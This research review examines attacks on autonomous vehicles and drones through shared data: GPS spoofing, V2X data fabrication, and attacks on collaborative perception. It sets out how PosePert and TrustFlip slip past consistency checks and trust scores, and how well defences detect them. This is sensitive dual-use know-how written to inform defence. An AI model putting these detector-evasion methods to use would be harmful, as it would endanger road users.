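# How exchanging data with other vehicles, satellites, drones and cloud services exposes autonomous systems to attack

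## What autonomous systems receive from others, and what can go wrong with it

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions, with little or no moment-to-moment human direction. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, uncrewed boats and walking robots. Most of them depend on data or commands from other vehicles, satellites, roadside sensors or remote servers. Each of these separate parties is an entity. A compromised entity is one that an attacker fully or partly controls, though others may still take it for genuine. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can insert data or commands or block them from arriving.

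A robotaxi gets its position and the time from navigation satellites. Over V2X radio (vehicle-to-everything, meaning messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and networks), nearby cars broadcast their position and speed, and may add what their sensors have detected. A roadside unit, a fixed radio station with its own storage and computer, can send map updates and take part in this sensor data sharing, as *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) describes. A ride-hailing platform sends the pickup address, remote staff answer queries from the car, and the operator sends new software and newly trained models.

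A delivery drone receives similar data but has fewer backups. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a radio or mobile-phone link for commands, cloud services that coordinate low-altitude traffic, and GPS. Most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted airspace and return home, whereas a robotaxi can check its GPS position against its cameras and laser sensors.

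Autonomous systems are also exposed to attack before they start moving. In *SoK*, a survey of 1,899 studies on attacks against unmanned vehicles, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh point out that operators often load routes and no-go areas over the same ports that technicians use for maintenance, so a security flaw in a repair laptop can also compromise the mission plan.

### Where outside data enters the control loop

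*Convergence of Communications, Control, and Machine Learning* (Zeng, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that a connected vehicle repeats. Sensors and radio links collect measurements. State estimation combines these into a best guess of where the vehicle is, how it is moving and what surrounds it. A motion planner picks a path and target speed, a controller compares the target with the estimate, and the actuators turn the difference into steering, braking or thrust.

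Control engineers write a controller as u = π(y, r), where the policy π computes the actuator command u from the measured output y and the reference r that the system should follow. Satellite positions and neighbours' reports enter through y. Maps affect both y and r, because the vehicle uses them to locate itself and to plan. Trip requests and remote advice change r. A software or model update instead replaces π itself, or the estimator or planner that feeds it.

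Feedback can correct only errors that appear in the measurement. If an attacker adds a constant offset b to a position reading, the controller receives y = x + b, where x is the true position. A well-tuned controller drives y to the target position r, so the vehicle settles at x = r − b. A drone whose position signal is shifted 10 metres to the east will therefore fly 10 metres west of its route while its log shows a tracking error of zero.

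Combining several sources reduces the error from a false offset but doesn't remove it. If the estimator takes a weighted average, the error is the sum of each source's offset times its weight. With four equally weighted sensors and the same offset on three of them, the estimate is off by three quarters of that offset, and a majority vote would choose the false value. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulation close to this case, in which an attacker could falsify three of a car's four sensors to disturb its spacing from other cars. A neural network learned to put nearly all the weight on the fourth sensor, using its memory of the car's earlier motion as evidence that the attacker had not falsified.

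### Why learned components are vulnerable

In learning-based control, training on data, instead of hand-written rules, produces the step from sensor data to action or the perception that feeds it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) shows how much these methods differ in the guarantees they offer. Some learn a model of the machine's dynamics and a bound on the model's error, which engineers can use to prove, under stated assumptions, that the machine stays stable and within its limits. Model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error without a model of the dynamics, has no intrinsic guarantee of this kind. Even the proofs assume that noise stays within a known range or follows a known distribution, and an attacker's data doesn't have to do either.

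A trained component can go wrong on a false input that looks entirely ordinary. A reported car 20 metres ahead, of normal size and speed, produces the same numbers whether or not the car exists, and braking is the correct response to those numbers. A hand-written controller would brake too, but training can add to the problem. If the training data contained only honest reports from neighbouring vehicles, the component learned how heavily to weigh such reports without any examples of false ones.

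The other way is specific to learned functions. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews attacks in which changes to an image too small for a person to notice make a network misclassify it, and physical versions that use stickers on traffic signs. A network learns the boundaries between classes from examples, and a boundary can lie very close to a normal image in a direction that no example covered. In a moving machine, the mistake passes into planning and control with little human oversight, and trajectory optimisation can amplify it. It is harder to say how often this happens on real roads, because only 79 of the 237 papers in the review concern autonomous systems, and the other 158 concern computer vision in general.

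### Five properties of a message

A message is safe to act on only if its sender is genuine, its content is unaltered, true and current, and it is available when needed. A message can pass a check for one of these properties and still lack another.

Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and carry nothing that establishes who sent them, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate a satellite, an attack known as spoofing. Attackers can also alter the content of messages. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which weak encryption on a drone's Wi-Fi link let researchers get between the operator and the aircraft and inject their own commands. The standard remedy for both problems is authentication, which means checking who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way.

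Securing a communication link does not ensure that the data sent over it is true. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues) calls this the harder problem, because a malicious participant may hold legitimate credentials, correctly sign a false report and send it over a secure link, an attack known as data fabrication. The motive can be petty. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) gives the example of autonomous cars at an intersection, each trying to go first, where one participant could gain a few seconds by deceiving the others.

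Even a true message is no longer fresh if it arrives too late. If a vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, a position report that is half a second old is wrong by 15 metres. Hamad and Steinhorst describe delay attacks on the Precision Time Protocol, which many networked machines use to synchronise their clocks. The attacker delays selected timing messages without changing their content, so the messages pass every integrity check while the clocks drift apart.

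Availability fails when a message does not arrive. Jamming a small drone's command link can trigger its fallback behaviour, which is what the machine does on its own when it loses an outside source or flags it as unreliable. Depending on its settings, the drone hovers, flies home or lands. Flying home usually needs GPS, so an attacker who also jams GPS can remove that option.

Regulation covers these properties unevenly. UN Regulation No. 155 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), which governs the approval of vehicle types for cybersecurity, has an annex of threats and matching countermeasures. The annex lists malicious V2X messages as a separate threat and requires vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages they receive. These checks confirm who sent a message and that it was not altered, but not that it is true. For denial of service, the annex calls for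 measures to detect an attack and recover from it. Manufacturers can go further in their own risk assessments, but detecting false information from a sender with valid credentials requires a second, independent source of the same information. Hamad and colleagues warn that such a source may not exist. A neighbouring vehicle's report is often useful because nobody else could see what it describes.

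### The arithmetic of exposure

If every entity in a group can exchange data with every other, 20 entities have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible links and 40 have 780. The number of links grows roughly with the square of the group's size, and any link can carry false data.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of the twenty members, independently of the rest. The chance that all twenty are sound is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 33%.

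When many machines rely on the same service, key, model or signal, they can all fail together. Suppose twenty machines share a single flaw that an attacker has a 2% chance of finding. The attacker is less likely to compromise at least one machine than if each had its own independent flaw with the same 2% chance of being found, but finding the shared flaw exposes all twenty.

| Twenty entities, 2% risk | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
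|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 33% | 2% |
| Two or more compromised | 6% | 2% |
| All twenty compromised | about 1 in 10^34 | 2% |
| Average number compromised | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average is the same in both columns, so a risk assessment based only on expected losses cannot distinguish the two cases, but a defence that works in one may fail in the other. A consistency check, which compares reports from several sources and flags the one that disagrees, suits the independent case because a machine sending false data will nearly always be outnumbered. The check is useless against the shared flaw because twenty compromised machines can all send the same false report.

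Real fleets fall between the columns, probably closer to the right-hand one, because cars of one model run the same software and call the same servers. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) covers 649 vulnerabilities reproduced on real vehicles, of which the largest share, 37.8%, lay in cloud platforms. Most came from eight competitions in China in which teams attacked cars without inside documentation, so the shares partly reflect what contestants could reach. The cars were connected models in general, not only self-driving ones. A flaw in a cloud platform usually affects more than one car. In 2024, for example, researchers found an authorization error that let anyone with a Kia's licence plate number control the car remotely.

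The Volkswagen group had a similar data breach late that year. According to Hamad and colleagues, a debugging feature left active on a server exposed a copy of the server's memory. The copy contained access keys to 9.5 terabytes of vehicle data, including months of location records. This one forgotten setting compromised the privacy of about 800,000 customers, though nobody used the breach to move a car.

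### What isolation would cost

One response to these numbers is to disconnect. Hamad and Steinhorst report that car engineers are debating whether future vehicles should rely only on their own sensors, which gives attackers fewer ways in, or take guidance from infrastructure. A car's own sensors cannot detect what is round a corner, but a nearby vehicle or a roadside camera can. Collaborative perception addresses this limit by combining sensor data from several vehicles into one picture of the road.

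Isolation would also leave known faults in place. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled cars whose software struggled with directions from police and repaired it with an over-the-air update, without bringing the cars into a workshop, according to The Daily Car News' *Waymo recalls robotaxis over software that struggles with police directions* (2026). An update can arrive quickly and still fail to fix the fault. The same month, federal regulators were asking whether an earlier Waymo update had worked, because reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

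Autonomous vehicles also receive help from people. An inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that self-driving car companies still rely on remote workers to get their vehicles through difficult situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars, which can reject their advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers two to four metres in that time, before a worker has considered the request, so remote help is poorly suited to emergency braking but reasonable for deciding how to get past a blocked lane.

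That division of labour also appears in research on cloud-assisted control. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) divides control into stabilisation over milliseconds, safety supervision over seconds, optimisation over minutes and learning over longer periods. It proposes keeping the fast safety loops on or near the machine and giving the cloud the slow, data-heavy work, so that a cloud outage reduces efficiency first. Operators still have to trust cloud providers, software suppliers and model repositories, and an unsafe model update can change the machine's physical behaviour even when every fast loop runs locally.

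Adding backup links is less reliable protection than it seems. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe a "redundancy paradox" in which an attacker who disrupts the strong channel can push a vehicle onto a weaker or unauthenticated backup. Hamad and colleagues go further and conclude that designers should remove connections and features a system does not strictly need. That seems right for a telemetry service that mainly gathers customer data. It is harder to apply to an update channel, because attackers can get in through it but it also delivers the fixes for other vulnerabilities.

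### Three routes of spread

Once a false input has got into one machine, it can reach others through data, through physical motion or through software.

A false report spreads when a machine accepts it, merges it with its own data and passes the result on. The next machine then receives the false information from a legitimate sender with a valid signature. If it also receives the original report, it may count the two as independent confirmation.

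A false detection in one car can affect the cars behind it without any message being sent. If a car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, the car behind correctly senses that it has slowed and correctly brakes too. Authentication cannot prevent this, because there is no message to sign. The effect on cars further back depends on string stability, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a line of vehicles. If each follower multiplies the disturbance by 0.9, about a third of it remains after ten cars, but if the factor is 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times its original size.

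Malicious software can reach vehicles through the same systems that deliver their legitimate software. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) counts update mechanisms and training pipelines as part of a vehicle's attack surface, and the UN regulation lists the theft of a software provider's keys, which would let an attacker send an update that every car accepts as valid. The effect of false data fades when the next true measurement arrives, and a wave of braking dies out in stable traffic, but malicious software stays in the vehicle after the link is cut. Removing it usually takes another update, sent over a channel that the attacker may still control.

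## False sensor data shared between cars

In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data, so someone who controls one car can make another car detect false objects or miss real ones. The shared data usually comes from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The attackers in this section have valid credentials, so the receiving car has to check the content of the data.

### Three forms of sharing

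Systems differ in how much each car processes its data before sending it. In early fusion, cars send raw lidar points, and the receiver merges them into one point cloud before looking for objects. In intermediate fusion, each car runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting feature map, a grid covering the road in which every cell holds a list of learned numbers. The receiver combines the maps and runs the remaining layers, which output a bounding box around each object. In late fusion, each car detects the objects itself and sends only the boxes.

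Sharing raw lidar points takes the most bandwidth. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a lidar frame as about 4 megabytes and the width of the V2X radio band as about 20 megahertz. At ten frames a second, a single car would need to send 320 megabits per second, or 16 bits per second per hertz, which is several times what vehicle radios achieve. A bounding box takes only about eight numbers (position, size, heading and confidence), so fifty objects fit in less than 2 kilobytes.

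Feature maps are usually smaller than raw sensor data and larger than lists of detected boxes, but their size depends on the design. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) used one detector whose map has 32 × 32 cells of 256 numbers each, or about 1 megabyte at four bytes per number. Its other detector produces three maps that total about 11 megabytes before compression, more than the raw frame. Intermediate fusion therefore saves bandwidth only if cars compress the maps or send selected parts. Most research concentrates on it because feature maps compress well and keep context that a list of boxes loses.

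An attacker also alters different data in each of the three forms. In late fusion, the attacker can add a box for a car that does not exist. Erasing a real car is much harder, because other cars still report it. In early fusion, false points have to look like something a lidar could have recorded, with plausible laser angles, point density and shadows. In intermediate fusion, the feature values have no such physical meaning, so a receiver can check little more than whether they lie in the normal range. However, honest cars also send features for the same patch of road, and the false ones have to outweigh them.

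### Inventing and erasing cars

In 2021, James Tu and colleagues published the first attack on intermediate fusion. It aimed to cause as many detection errors as possible, which made it powerful but easy to notice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced it in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), and the victim's detector produced an average of 56 false boxes per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. When they aimed the attack at one chosen spot, it succeeded in only 14% to 22% of cases.

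Zhang, Jin and colleagues then developed attacks that add a fake object or erase a real one at a chosen place. Waiting for the other cars' current data would leave the attacker too little time to reply, so these attacks use the previous frame to prepare false data for the next one. In simulated traffic, they succeeded in 86% to 87% of cases against early fusion. Against intermediate fusion, they added fake objects in 90% of cases and erased real ones in 99%.

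The team also tested the attacks on recordings from three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, using Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, a fake car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped in the middle of a right turn to let it pass. In another, the attack hid an approaching car while the victim car merged into the other car's lane. The hidden car reappeared in the last five of 50 frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision in the replay.

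Later attacks were harder to notice. Many fusion networks use attention, a set of learned weights that determine how much each car's features count at each location. SOMBRA, an attack by Wang, Muller and colleagues, raises the weight on the attacker's own features so that much smaller changes can erase an object. It succeeded in 99% of cases, and the attacker had to communicate only with the victim.

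Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, pointed out that indiscriminate changes produce many false objects, which defences can easily detect. Their attack instead places errors in the victim's blind spots, where no sensor on the victim's car can contradict them. However, errors there also tend to matter less. In an example examined by Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim.

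### How the main consistency checks work

Consistency checks can compare patches of ground, finished detections, tracked objects or feature maps. Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), the defence that Zhang, Jin and colleagues published with their attacks, compares patches of ground. Each car sends an occupancy map of about 10 kilobytes that divides the road into free, occupied and unknown areas. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps and drops the disputed areas, but keeps its own observations.

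CAD then compares the merged map with the detected boxes. A box on free ground suggests an invented object, and occupied ground outside every box suggests an erased one. If either area exceeds a threshold, CAD raises an alarm. It detected 91.5% of the team's attacks with a false alarm rate of about 3%, but it works only where at least one honest car can see the spot.

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, which compares finished detections. A car detects objects alone, then again with data from a random subgroup of the other cars. If the two results are similar enough, it accepts the subgroup. Otherwise it tries another subgroup, and if it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own sensors.

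Suppose a share η of the other cars are attackers, the car draws subgroups of s, and it makes N attempts. The chance that at least one subgroup contains no attacker is

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N.

If 20% of the cars are attackers, a subgroup of five has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of containing none. Drawing twelve subgroups raises the chance of getting at least one without attackers to 99%, but each draw requires another run of the detector. The similarity test also has to tolerate some disagreement, because honest cars are useful precisely when they report objects that the receiver missed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* that a comparison of the whole scene can fail to flag a disagreement about a single object.

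*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents a Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) that continually estimates how far to trust each sender and each tracked object. MATE first works out what each sender's lidar should be able to detect, so that a car does not lose trust for missing something hidden behind a building. It then raises trust when reports match and lowers it when a sender fails to report an object it should have detected.

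MATE represents trust in a sender as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Its parameters α and β count supporting and contradicting evidence, and the average trust is α / (α + β). A new sender might start with α = β = 1, which gives a trust of 0.5. Eight confirmed reports, each counted in full, would raise it to 0.9. One contradiction would then lower it to about 0.82, and MATE can give contradictions extra weight so that trust falls faster than it rises. Senders with low trust have less influence on the combined picture. In simulation, MATE identified compromised senders with nearly 90% accuracy.

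Three other defences examine the feature maps:

- LUCIA, which Wang, Muller and colleagues designed against SOMBRA, adds up the differences between each sender's entire feature map and the receiver's own. The larger the total, the less attention the fusion network gives that sender. This prevented about 95% of targeted attempts to erase an object.
- MADE, by Zhao and colleagues, runs two tests on each sender. One measures how much the receiver's boxes change when it adds the sender's data. The other uses a network trained to reconstruct the changes that honest data causes in the fused features, and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious. MADE flags a sender if one test gives very strong evidence or both give fairly strong evidence.
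- *CP-Guard+* (2025) trains a network to place honest feature differences close together and malicious ones far away, which requires examples of attacks to train on.

Most of these defences use the car's own perception as the reference. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Vehicles Can Lie* that an attacker can corrupt this perception too, for example by aiming a laser at the lidar. Their method instead compares the current detections with an earlier frame that was accepted. Successive unattacked frames had a similarity of about 0.8, while attacked ones rarely exceeded 0.3. The method assumes that the first frame is correct.

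Later tests by other researchers were less favourable than the original results. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested the defences against attacks on one to three objects. ROBOSAC detected about 1% of these attacks, while LUCIA and MATE separated attackers from honest cars little better than chance. *GLST* (2026) found that LUCIA worked well against one attacker but poorly against several. With two attackers, honest cars had an average trust score of 0.68 and malicious ones 0.62, which makes it hard to set a threshold between them. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), an attack that adapts to the defences reduced their success rates by up to 62%.

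### PosePert: moving a real car by half a metre

An attacker who invents or erases objects close to the victim creates large inconsistencies, but doing so far away matters less. Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed PosePert to avoid this trade-off. It keeps every object in the scene but slightly moves the box around a real car near the victim. In their driving scenarios, the false position was never more than 0.5 metres from the true one.

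The danger depends on the direction of the shift. In a "move-in" attack, a car in the next lane appears to drift towards the victim, which may brake for no reason. In a "move-out" attack, a car in the victim's path appears to be clear of the lane, and the victim may brake too late.

The attacker controls one participating car and its software. Cars that share features usually run the same perception network, so the attacker can study the victim's network by inspecting the copy in the attacker's own car. Researchers call this white-box access. Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software and can't use the other cars' data from the current frame.

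To move the box, PosePert replaces the attacker's features around the target with features that describe a car at the false position. This alone often fails because the other cars still send features for the true position. PosePert therefore amplifies the false features and refines them with a small trained network. Too much amplification distorts the box that the detector produces. The process takes about 36 milliseconds, well within a lidar cycle.

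The researchers tested four fusion models on OPV2V, a simulated dataset with two to five collaborating cars per scene, and V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors. AttFusion weights the cars' features by attention, V2VNet passes messages between cars, and CoBEVT uses a transformer, a network built from layers of attention. HEAL translates features from cars with different sensors or networks into a common form.

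In the single-frame tests, they tried to move a box by 0.5 to 2 metres in a random direction. They counted an attack as successful if the detected box and the intended false box had an overlap ratio above 0.5. This ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Fusion model | Dataset | Single-frame success |
|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | OPV2V | 75% |
| V2VNet | OPV2V | 94% |
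| CoBEVT | OPV2V | 93% |
| HEAL, attacker and victim with different networks | OPV2V-H, a mixed-sensor version of OPV2V | 88% |
| AttFusion | V2X-Real | 76% |

This criterion is lenient for the smallest shifts, because a box that has not moved can still overlap a target half a metre away by more than 0.5. An adapted version of the 2023 feature attack met the criterion in 9% to 15% of OPV2V cases without bringing the boxes any closer to their targets on average. PosePert's rates are far higher, so most of its successes reflect real movement. Honest cars close to the target weakened the attack only slightly.

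### Why a small shift passes the checks

An attacker might report a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide as being 0.5 metres to the side of its true position. The false and true bounding boxes share 4 × 1.5 = 6 square metres and together cover 4 × 2.5 = 10 square metres, so their overlap ratio is 0.6. A defence that matches boxes by overlap will usually treat them as the same car.

The shift leaves a strip of 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres on each side. On one side, the false box covers free ground, and on the other, part of the real car sticks out of the box. CAD tests these two kinds of conflict separately, so the relevant figure is 2 square metres, not the total of 4. Zhang, Zhang and Mao give CAD's threshold as about 2.7 square metres, which neither strip reaches.

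Their appendix, however, gives a threshold of 1.7 square metres for the experiments, which a full 2-square-metre strip would exceed. The strip counts in full only if the honest cars have mapped all of it as free, and part of it may be hidden from them or too close to the car to classify. The shift is also often smaller or in another direction. A half-metre shift along the car's length leaves only 1 square metre at each end. The measured result is therefore more informative than the geometry. CAD detected 4.6% of attacks with shifts under half a metre.

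Feature comparisons also miss the attack, because it changes too few locations to move the average much. The feature map in these experiments has 704 × 200 = 140,800 locations, and by one estimate in the paper a shift changes about 50 of them, or 0.04%. If the difference between two cars' features is ten times its normal size at those 50 locations and normal everywhere else, the average difference over the whole map rises by only 0.3%, far less than the ordinary variation between two honest cars with different views. Elsewhere the paper estimates about 400 changed locations, which would raise the average by 2.6%. In the experiments, LUCIA's trust score for the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

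Comparing a frame with an earlier one would probably fail too, though Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not test this. Yu and colleagues measure similarity by counting the boxes that match between frames. In a scene with 20 objects, even if the shifted car found no match, the other 19 would give a similarity of 19/21, or 0.90, which is above Yu and colleagues' normal value of 0.8.

### From a shifted box to the brakes

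An error in the fused detection passes into software that runs entirely inside the victim's car. The tracker links boxes from frame to frame and estimates each object's speed and direction. The researchers used AB3DMOT, which relies on a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending each new measurement with the position expected from earlier motion. The filter smooths out random errors, but not these, because they all point the same way.

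A small error in a car's reported position can become a large error in its predicted path. The attack lasts three frames, or about 0.3 seconds. If the reported position moves half a metre sideways in that time, the car appears to be drifting at 1.7 metres per second. At that speed, it would move 3.3 metres over the next two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. The tracker's smoothing reduces this effect. In the experiments, the shifts led to about 1.4 metres of cumulative tracking error, which the prediction network amplified to between 3 and 5 metres.

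The paper's headline figure is higher, an average deviation of almost 10 metres in the predicted path. Its plot of individual cases shows a median deviation of about 3 metres for the attacks as carried out and about 9 metres for the paths the attacker was trying to produce. The 3-metre median seems a better guide to what PosePert achieved.

A wrong prediction matters only if it changes what the car does, so the researchers counted a case as dangerous if the target's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. Without an attack, the closest distance was typically 4.6 metres. On OPV2V, 25% to 46% of cases became dangerous when the attacker could also inspect the victim's prediction network, which the rest of the paper does not assume. The attacker didn't need this access, since 38% to 50% of cases became dangerous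 when the attacker planned with a different prediction network from the victim's. On the real recordings in V2X-Real, only 7% to 11% of cases became dangerous.

Recorded data can't show how the victim would react, so the researchers also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the victim's perception, prediction and cruise control active. Move-in attacks caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 scenarios. The victim slowed by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. Move-out attacks delayed braking and increased the risk of collision in 4 of 10 scenarios. The time left before impact fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in two of the cases shown the victim hit the obstacle, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

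The simulation shows that the error can affect the car's braking, but with so few runs, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 43% to 95% for the braking result and 12% to 74% for the collision result. The simulation also had only two collaborating cars, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false data.

The failed attacks show that the error can be stopped during tracking, prediction or planning. In some cases, the shift was too small to affect the tracker's output. In others, the target was crossing at a right angle, and its predicted path led away from the victim whatever the attacker did. One false lane change reached the planner but appeared too far ahead to require braking.

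### What PoseGuard detects

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence, PoseGuard, that looks for anomalies around individual objects instead of across the whole map. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's own planned path, then compares each one's position in the combined data with its position from the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, PoseGuard cuts out the part of each feature map around the object and compares the cars' features there. In this small area, the attack makes the features differ by three to nine times the normal amount.

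The researchers set every defence to raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases, so a detection rate of about 5% is no better than chance.

| Defence | Single frame, OPV2V, shifts of 0.5–2 m | Driving scenarios, OPV2V, shifts up to 0.5 m | Driving scenarios, V2X-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | about 6% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–8% | about 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | about 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

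ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5% of attacks in the single-frame tests. The researchers did not test CP-Guard+. PoseGuard was clearly the best defence in every column, but it missed about half the attacks on real recordings.

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification, which an attacker can leave out. Without amplification or trained correction, PosePert still succeeded in 42% to 68% of single-frame OPV2V tests, and PoseGuard's detection rate fell to between 9% and 15%. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore accept a lower success rate in order to be rarely detected. The researchers describe this trade-off and do not claim that PoseGuard is a complete solution.

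The single-frame comparison also used only the last of PoseGuard's three steps. The second step drops any object whose position in the combined data is close enough to its position from the car's own sensors. If an overlap of 0.6 counts as close enough, that step would discard the half-metre attack before PoseGuard examined the features.

False alarms are also a practical problem. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate would mean one false alarm every two seconds for each object that reached the last step, if frames are independent. A usable system would have to combine evidence over several frames. It would also need a rule for what to do after an alarm, which PoseGuard leaves to other work. An obvious rule is to exclude the suspected sender, but attackers can exploit it to get an honest car excluded.

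A simpler defence against PosePert would be for the victim to ignore outside data about nearby cars, which are the cars PosePert targets and which the victim's own sensors can often detect. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider this option but say that doing it reliably without also losing information about hidden objects remains an open problem. They also consider secure hardware that would certify that a car had not altered its sensor data, but judge it too slow for real-time sharing.

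### Limits of the evidence

All the driving results come from simulation or recorded data, and the software is open-source research code. Commercial systems may have unpublished defences. The researchers also tested only modular driving systems, which use separate software for perception, tracking, prediction and planning. A single network trained to go from sensor data to driving actions might react differently.

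The need for white-box access probably limits attackers less than it seems to. Wang, Muller and colleagues point out that manufacturers may have to share perception models to make their cars compatible, and that attackers can also extract a model from a car they own. PosePert worked against a victim with a different network when HEAL translated the features. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) adapts the blind-spot attack so that the attacker never needs to inspect or query the victim's model. It is still unknown whether an attacker could shift a box by a precise distance under those conditions.

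A more important limit is that none of these studies tests feature sharing in regular service on public roads, although Zhang, Jin and colleagues mention road trials of vehicle communication in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. Research from November 2026 still uses the same kinds of simulated and recorded datasets. The existing standards for sharing sensor data, from SAE International and the European standards body ETSI, are built around lists of detected objects. Feature sharing would also require manufacturers to agree on a common feature format.

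Those object lists are a form of late fusion. An attacker can shift a car's reported position by half a metre just by changing the coordinates of its box, without knowing anything about anyone's neural network. The victim may still have its own detection of the same car, though, to compare with the reported position.

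## Trust scores that expel an honest car

Consistency checks treat a car as probably sending false data if its data disagrees with that of other cars. That works only if honest cars nearly always agree. But honest cars scan the same object from different sides and distances, so a detector may find it in one car's lidar scan and miss it in another's.

Defences can flag honest cars even when nobody is attacking. In the traffic simulations in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, MATE, which scores senders by how well their reports match, flagged 22% to 28% of honest cars before any attack began. If four honest cars each face an independent 22% risk of being flagged, MATE will flag at least one of them 63% of the time. The paper's own method, SABER, flagged about 1.5% of honest cars or fewer, but its designers chose the thresholds for both methods.

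### An object that one car cannot see

An attacker can also cause such disagreements deliberately. In TrustFlip, an attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker puts an object on the road that most cars detect as a vehicle but one chosen car, the victim, does not. The victim's report then conflicts with the others, so the defence lowers its trust in the victim or drops its data. The attacker does this without hacking a car, forging a message or jamming a sensor. Every message is authentic and matches what the sender's detector found.

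The majority is right that the object exists, but the defence wrongly treats the outvoted car as dishonest.

Such an object is hard to design because cars behind it and beside it see some of the same surfaces. When the researchers optimised a plain box for both views, the victim missed it in 73% of cases, but the other cars detected it in only 37%. They therefore started from three shapes that already did part of the job:

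- The altered car has a normal body with a reshaped rear.
- The attached panel is a small flat structure mounted behind an ordinary car.
- The hollow shape consists of two parallel boards about as long as a car. From directly behind, laser pulses pass between the boards, while from the side they look like a vehicle.

The researchers optimised the shapes for a victim within a 5° cone behind the object, which is about 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. The attacker therefore has to tow or carry the object ahead of the victim in the same lane, while at least one other participating car sees it from a different angle. The alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Random heading errors of up to 10° reduced the share of scenarios in which MATE flagged the victim from 88% to 86% for the altered car, and from 67% to 47% for the hollow shape.

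The attacker also needs to know the perception network, the defence and its thresholds in advance. During the attack, the attacker only needs to know the road layout and roughly where the cars are.

### How often the defences flagged the victim

Liu and colleagues added simulated lidar returns from the objects to 430 ten-frame OPV2V scenarios, each with two to five cars, and to real recordings from V2X-Real. They tested four defences and four perception models. Cars share finished detections when they use PIXOR or PointPillars, and feature maps when they use AttFusion or Where2comm. Where2comm sends only the parts of the map that its network rates as informative.

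| Defence and perception model | Dataset | Victim flagged, no attack | Victim flagged, most effective shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PointPillars | OPV2V | 12.9% | 87.8% (altered car) |
| MATE, PIXOR | OPV2V | 19.7% | 42.9% (all three shapes) |
| MATE, PointPillars | V2X-Real | 27.8% | 55.2% (altered car) |
| MADE, AttFusion | OPV2V | 9.9% | 52.1% (altered car) |
| MADE, AttFusion | V2X-Real | 9.3% | 44.4% (altered car) |
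| LUCIA, AttFusion | OPV2V | 31.7% | 39.1% (hollow shape) |
| LUCIA, Where2comm | OPV2V | 36.6% | 57.5% (hollow shape) |
| CAD, PointPillars | OPV2V | not reported | 50.8% (hollow shape) |

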